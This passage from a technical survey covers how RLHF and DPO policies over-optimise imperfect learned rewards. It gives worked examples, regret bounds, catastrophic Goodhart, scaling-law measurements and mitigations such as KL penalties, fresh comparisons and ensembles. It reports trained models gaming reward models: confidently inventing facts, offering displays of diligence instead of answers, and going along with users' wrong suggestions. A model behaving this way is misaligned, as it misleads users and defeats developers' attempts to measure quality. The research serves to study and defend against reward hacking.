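Foster and colleagues also argued that better training rules alone could not match SpannerSampling. Their Theorem 4.1 covers algorithms that explore only with policies from the class they are training, as online DPO does, whatever loss they use. If the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, no such algorithm can be efficient in both labels and computing time. The hypothesis is that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic problem with n yes-or-no variables, takes time exponential in n, even for algorithms that make random choices.

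The hypothesis is false. Fortnow and Gasarch's blog *Computational Complexity* covered OpenAI's refutation in October 2026, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic's algorithm is deterministic, and a deterministic algorithm counts as a randomised one that doesn't use its coin flips, so the randomised hypothesis is false too. Theorem 4.1 is still validly deduced, but it relies on a false assumption, so it no longer gives a reason to think that training rules of this kind must be inefficient.

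The refutation also doesn't provide an efficient algorithm. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. A similar theorem might also follow from an assumption weaker than ETH. We don't yet know whether a better loss alone could make a method like online DPO explore efficiently.

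## How bad can a policy be when the learned reward is nearly right?

A policy can be terrible even if the learned reward is almost always right and training finds the best policy for that reward. Developers usually measure a reward model's error on responses from the reference policy, or something close to it. Optimisation then moves probability towards responses with high learned rewards, whether they are good or the reward model overrates them. A small average error before optimisation is therefore a poor guide to the error afterwards.

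### One wrong score in a million

Suppose the ordinary responses to a prompt all have a true reward of 0, and the reward model scores them correctly. The reference policy produces one other response with a probability of one in a million. Its true reward is −5, but the reward model gives it 20. The average error on the reference policy's responses is 0.000025. If 100,000 pairs of responses to this prompt were sampled from the reference policy for comparison, there would be an 82% chance that the bad response never appeared.

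With β = 1, the best policy for the learned reward multiplies the weight of the bad response by e²⁰, or about 485 million. Its weight becomes 485, while the ordinary responses together have a weight of 1. The bad response's probability is therefore 99.8%, and the average true reward is close to −5. With β = 2, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the bad response's probability is 2%.

In practice, ordinary responses differ in quality, so some optimisation helps. The table shows what happens if their true rewards are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model still scores them all correctly.

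| β | Probability of the bad response | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.9% | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| 1.5 | 33% | 7.1 | −1.2 |
| 1 | 99.7% | 19.9 | −5.0 |

True reward rises at first and then collapses, while the learned reward keeps going up. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

The same thing can happen with DPO. If a policy gives the bad response 99.8% probability, its implicit reward for that response is 20 higher than for the ordinary ones, so the implicit reward has the same tiny average error. The representation theorem guarantees that DPO's form can express both the right reward and this wrong one.

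The harm done by an error in the learned reward depends on which outputs it affects and which policies the optimiser can choose. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates this exactly for five possible outputs and two flawed reward functions, each with a largest error of 0.9. The first function overrates rare, poor outputs. An optimiser that can choose any policy raises the true reward from 0.31 to 0.67, but stronger optimisation then lowers it to 0.40. An optimiser that can adjust only one parameter ends at 0.60. With the second function, whose largest error is on an output that is already common, the one-parameter optimiser can lower the true reward to 0.04.

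### When does a small error guarantee a small loss?

A small enough average error guarantees low regret. A response with reference probability q contributes q times its error to the average, so if the average error is ε, the response's own error is at most ε/q. A policy that always picks the response with the highest learned reward therefore has a regret of at most ε/q_min, where q_min is the reference probability of the least likely response.

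In the example, this bound is 25 and the actual regret is 5. To guarantee a regret below 1, the average error would have to be below one in a million. Such a guarantee is unachievable for text, because there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens. The least likely one has a probability of at most 10^−470, and the average error would have to be even smaller.

A KL penalty makes the requirement less extreme. If the learned rewards span a range R, the best penalised policy makes no response more than e^(R/β) times as likely as before. Its average error on its own responses is therefore at most ε · e^(R/β). In the first version of the example, this bound is 0.55 at β = 2, close to the actual value of 0.54. At β = 1, the bound is about 12,000, which is too large to be useful. With β = 0.1 and rewards that span only 5 points, the factor e^(R/β) is about 5 × 10^21.

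For any fixed β, a reward model can also have an arbitrarily small average error and still lead to a bad best policy. If a bad response has probability q under the reference policy, the best policy gives it more than half the probability once its learned reward is β log(1/q) above that of every other response. This gap grows slowly as q shrinks, so the response's contribution to the average error goes to zero.

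Best-of-n selection has a similar weakness. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) proves a regret bound that grows with the reward model's largest error rather than its average error. But the risk is low when n is small. In the example, best-of-16 would return the bad response only about 16 times in a million.

### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what a KL penalty can do when the learned reward is the true reward plus an error with no upper limit. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t.

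In that case, a policy can get an enormous learned reward while hardly differing from the reference. Suppose errors exceed t with probability 1/t³, for every t above 1. A policy that draws 1% of its responses from those with errors above 1,000 raises the average learned reward by about 15, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. Drawing 0.001% from those with errors above a million gives the same gain at a divergence of only about 0.0003. Its other responses still follow the reference, so true quality need not improve. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

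In the DPO theorem, a heavy-tailed reward makes Z(x) infinite for every β, so no best policy exists. Kwa and colleagues show that policies with high learned reward and low divergence exist, but not that training will find them. They think it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing.

Light-tailed errors, such as normally distributed ones, can be harmless even when they are large. Kwa and colleagues prove that if such errors are independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the policy's average true reward grows without limit as β falls. This happens because exp((true reward + error)/β) splits into two factors, and the error factor raises the probability of good and bad responses equally, on average. If true rewards and errors both have a standard deviation of 1 and β = 1, the learned reward rises by 2 and the true reward by 1. A perfect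 reward model would have raised the true reward by the same amount at half the KL divergence. An average error of 0.8 therefore doesn't reduce the true reward here, although an average error of 0.000025 was ruinous in the earlier example.

Independence between error and quality is a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues give a case where errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but occur only on mediocre responses. Selecting for ever higher scores then yields only mediocre responses.

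They examined two open reward models to see which kind of error real ones have. Starling 7B's scores for 16,000 responses written by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normally distributed, and so did a 1.4-billion-parameter model's scores for random text. The distribution of Starling's scores for random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text that Starling would overrate. Outputting their best find 1% of the time would have added 13.35 to the KL divergence and only about 0.02 to the average score.

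This is decent evidence against heavy tails, but 16,000 samples would miss a one-in-a-million response more than 98% of the time. The tests also measured scores rather than errors, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent of quality.

### Does training reach rare errors?

The calculations so far describe the best policy for the learned reward. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that errors on responses that are improbable enough at the start have little effect on policy gradient training of a fixed length. This holds even with exact gradients, because each response's effect on the gradient is proportional to its probability. In the units of the previous section and without a penalty, the bad response would take about 50,000 units of training time to reach a probability of 50%, compared with about 5 if it had started at 1%. A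 run that relies on samples may never draw the response.

So RLHF may be safer in practice than its optimum, partly because training does not fully reach it. DPO lacks this protection because, as shown earlier, it can raise the probability of responses that nobody has sampled. The protection is also limited because an error often covers a whole style of answer, such as confidently making things up, which may be common from the start.

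### Early measurements

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model to label comparisons instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

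The gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curves were

best-of-n: d(a − b·d), reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d),

where a and b depend on the reward model and the method. The best-of-n curve, which they had chosen from data up to n = 1,000, correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. On that curve, the whole gain is gone by the time the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. Larger reward models and more comparisons made the decline milder.

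Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a related method called SLiC with seven values of β each. As the KL divergence grew, win rates judged by GPT-4 rose and then fell, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted them well. Under weak penalties, most runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. IPO was less prone to the decline, and the largest model trained with it showed little or none.

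Rafailov and colleagues also found that, among models of the same size, the accuracy of the implicit reward on preference pairs had almost no relation to the quality of the policy. This is expected if the harm comes from responses outside the pairs. In a small artificial task with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences not in the data.

### Measurements from 2026

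In newer experiments, the gold score levelled off on average instead of collapsing. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 2 billion parameters against learned reward models, with a KL penalty of β = 0.005, and used the average of two larger reward models as the gold score. By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the gain in learned reward had no matching gain in the gold score, but the gold score was at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak.

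That average hid serious failures. Wang and colleagues asked the trained models about 300 nonexistent things, such as studies, laws and towns. Policies trained against the Qwen reward model, which gives higher scores to confident detail, invented facts in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% and 95% before reinforcement learning. The Llama reward model rewards displays of diligence, and policies trained against it learned to explain how to look up an answer instead of giving it. The Llama policy's share of correct answers to ordinary factual questions fell from 35% to 2%. The prompts used to compute the gold score rarely contained false premises or unanswerable questions, so a flat gold score is weak evidence about how a policy handles them.

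Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how far it is worth optimising. In their model, the true rewards of responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no method can gain more than

s · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2M))),

if every response in the data is a possible answer to the prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons contain at most 2M responses, and the data carry no information about the rest. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises this limit by only 37%.

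In Aouad and colleagues' experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the best gold score grew roughly as the square root of log M. For the smallest reward model, log M without the square root fitted about as well. The experiments used best-of-n and a simulated optimum, so they did not test policy training.

They advise letting K grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Intuitively, raising a response's probability from q to nearly 1 takes a KL divergence of about log(1/q), and a dataset needs about 1/q responses to contain that response once. This limit on K therefore roughly keeps the policy among responses that the data could have included. But real datasets spread comparisons over many prompts, so how large K can safely be depends on how well the reward model generalises.

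Accuracy on held-out comparisons is a poor way to choose a reward model. Shang and colleagues trained four language models against 13 reward models each. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting gain in true reward was below 0.4, and sometimes negative. Ignoring mistakes on responses that score below the policy's average usually raised the correlation, but it stayed below 0.4. Similarly, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that reward models that reason before they judge beat answer-only versions on validation tasks, but this advantage shrank and often reversed when developers optimised a policy against the reward models.

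### Stronger penalties

Training without a penalty can make a policy much worse. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) optimised a language model against a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. Training lowered the true reward from 16.37 to 9.16 without a penalty, and raised it to 16.81 with the best KL penalty. Wang and colleagues found a smaller effect. The gold score fell 0.067 standard deviations from its peak with a penalty weight of β = 0.001, and at most 0.007 with β = 0.01 or 0.05, though they ran each of the larger values only once.

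A KL penalty limits the harm from optimizing an inaccurate reward, but it doesn't make the reward more accurate. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score at a given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that stopping early can prevent any fall in true reward if we know a limit on how far the learned and true rewards differ. It also notes that stopping early may miss true reward that further training would have gained.

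Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak, and they add a chi-squared penalty to DPO by changing one line. In the first version of the example, under a chi-squared penalty with β = 1, the bad response's probability rises from 1 in a million to only 11 in a million. But the penalty would limit a rare, excellent response just as much.

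Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on true reward that applies when the learned and true rewards are positively correlated under the starting policy. The limit depends on that correlation and on the chi-squared divergence. In the first version of the example, the correlation is −1, because the only response that differs from the rest is worse than the others but has a higher learned reward. When ordinary responses vary in quality, the correlation is 0.9997, and the theorem's penalty on moving to the bad response outweighs the gain in learned reward. In their language-model experiment, however, the chi-squared penalty scored only slightly better than the KL penalty (16.94 against 16.81), and the difference was within the variation between runs.

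### Fresh comparisons and ensembles

Fresh comparisons can correct the error in the learned reward. At β = 2, the policy in the first version of the example produces the bad response about 2% of the time. Among 1,000 comparisons of its own responses, about 42 would set the bad response against an ordinary one, and labellers would nearly always reject it. If the 1,000 comparisons came from the reference policy instead, there would be a 0.2% chance that any of them included the bad response.

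Gao and colleagues predicted that k rounds of fresh data would add b·d·log k to the gold score, so each round should help less than the last. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and a simulated labeller. Over-optimisation decreased, but for most methods the gains shrank after three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after four. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than the alternatives. Policies that had already over-optimised often failed to recover unless training restarted from the original model.

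Checks during training also help. Wang and colleagues chose responses at random to check, replaced the learned reward for each with the gold score, and subtracted a penalty if the learned reward had been much too high. With the expected penalty held fixed, checking 20% of responses instead of 2% raised the win rate by about 4 points, while rare checks with heavy penalties were barely better than no checks. Checking 20% of responses in a run as long as their main ones would take about 61,000 gold scores. Getting that many scores from people would be expensive, and the scores would need the same zero point as the learned reward.

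The case for ensembles is weaker. If one of five reward models gives a bad response 20 and the others correctly give it −5, the average is 0 and the policy does not learn to produce it. But if all five make the same mistake, averaging does not correct it. Eisenstein and colleagues, who showed how mismatched constants can distort an ensemble, concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

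Wang and colleagues used two reward models that disagreed about invented facts, so combining them might have reduced the fabrication. But each model scored answers that adopted a user's wrong suggestion about the same as answers that didn't, while the gold score was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower for those that did. An ensemble of the two would have missed that error.
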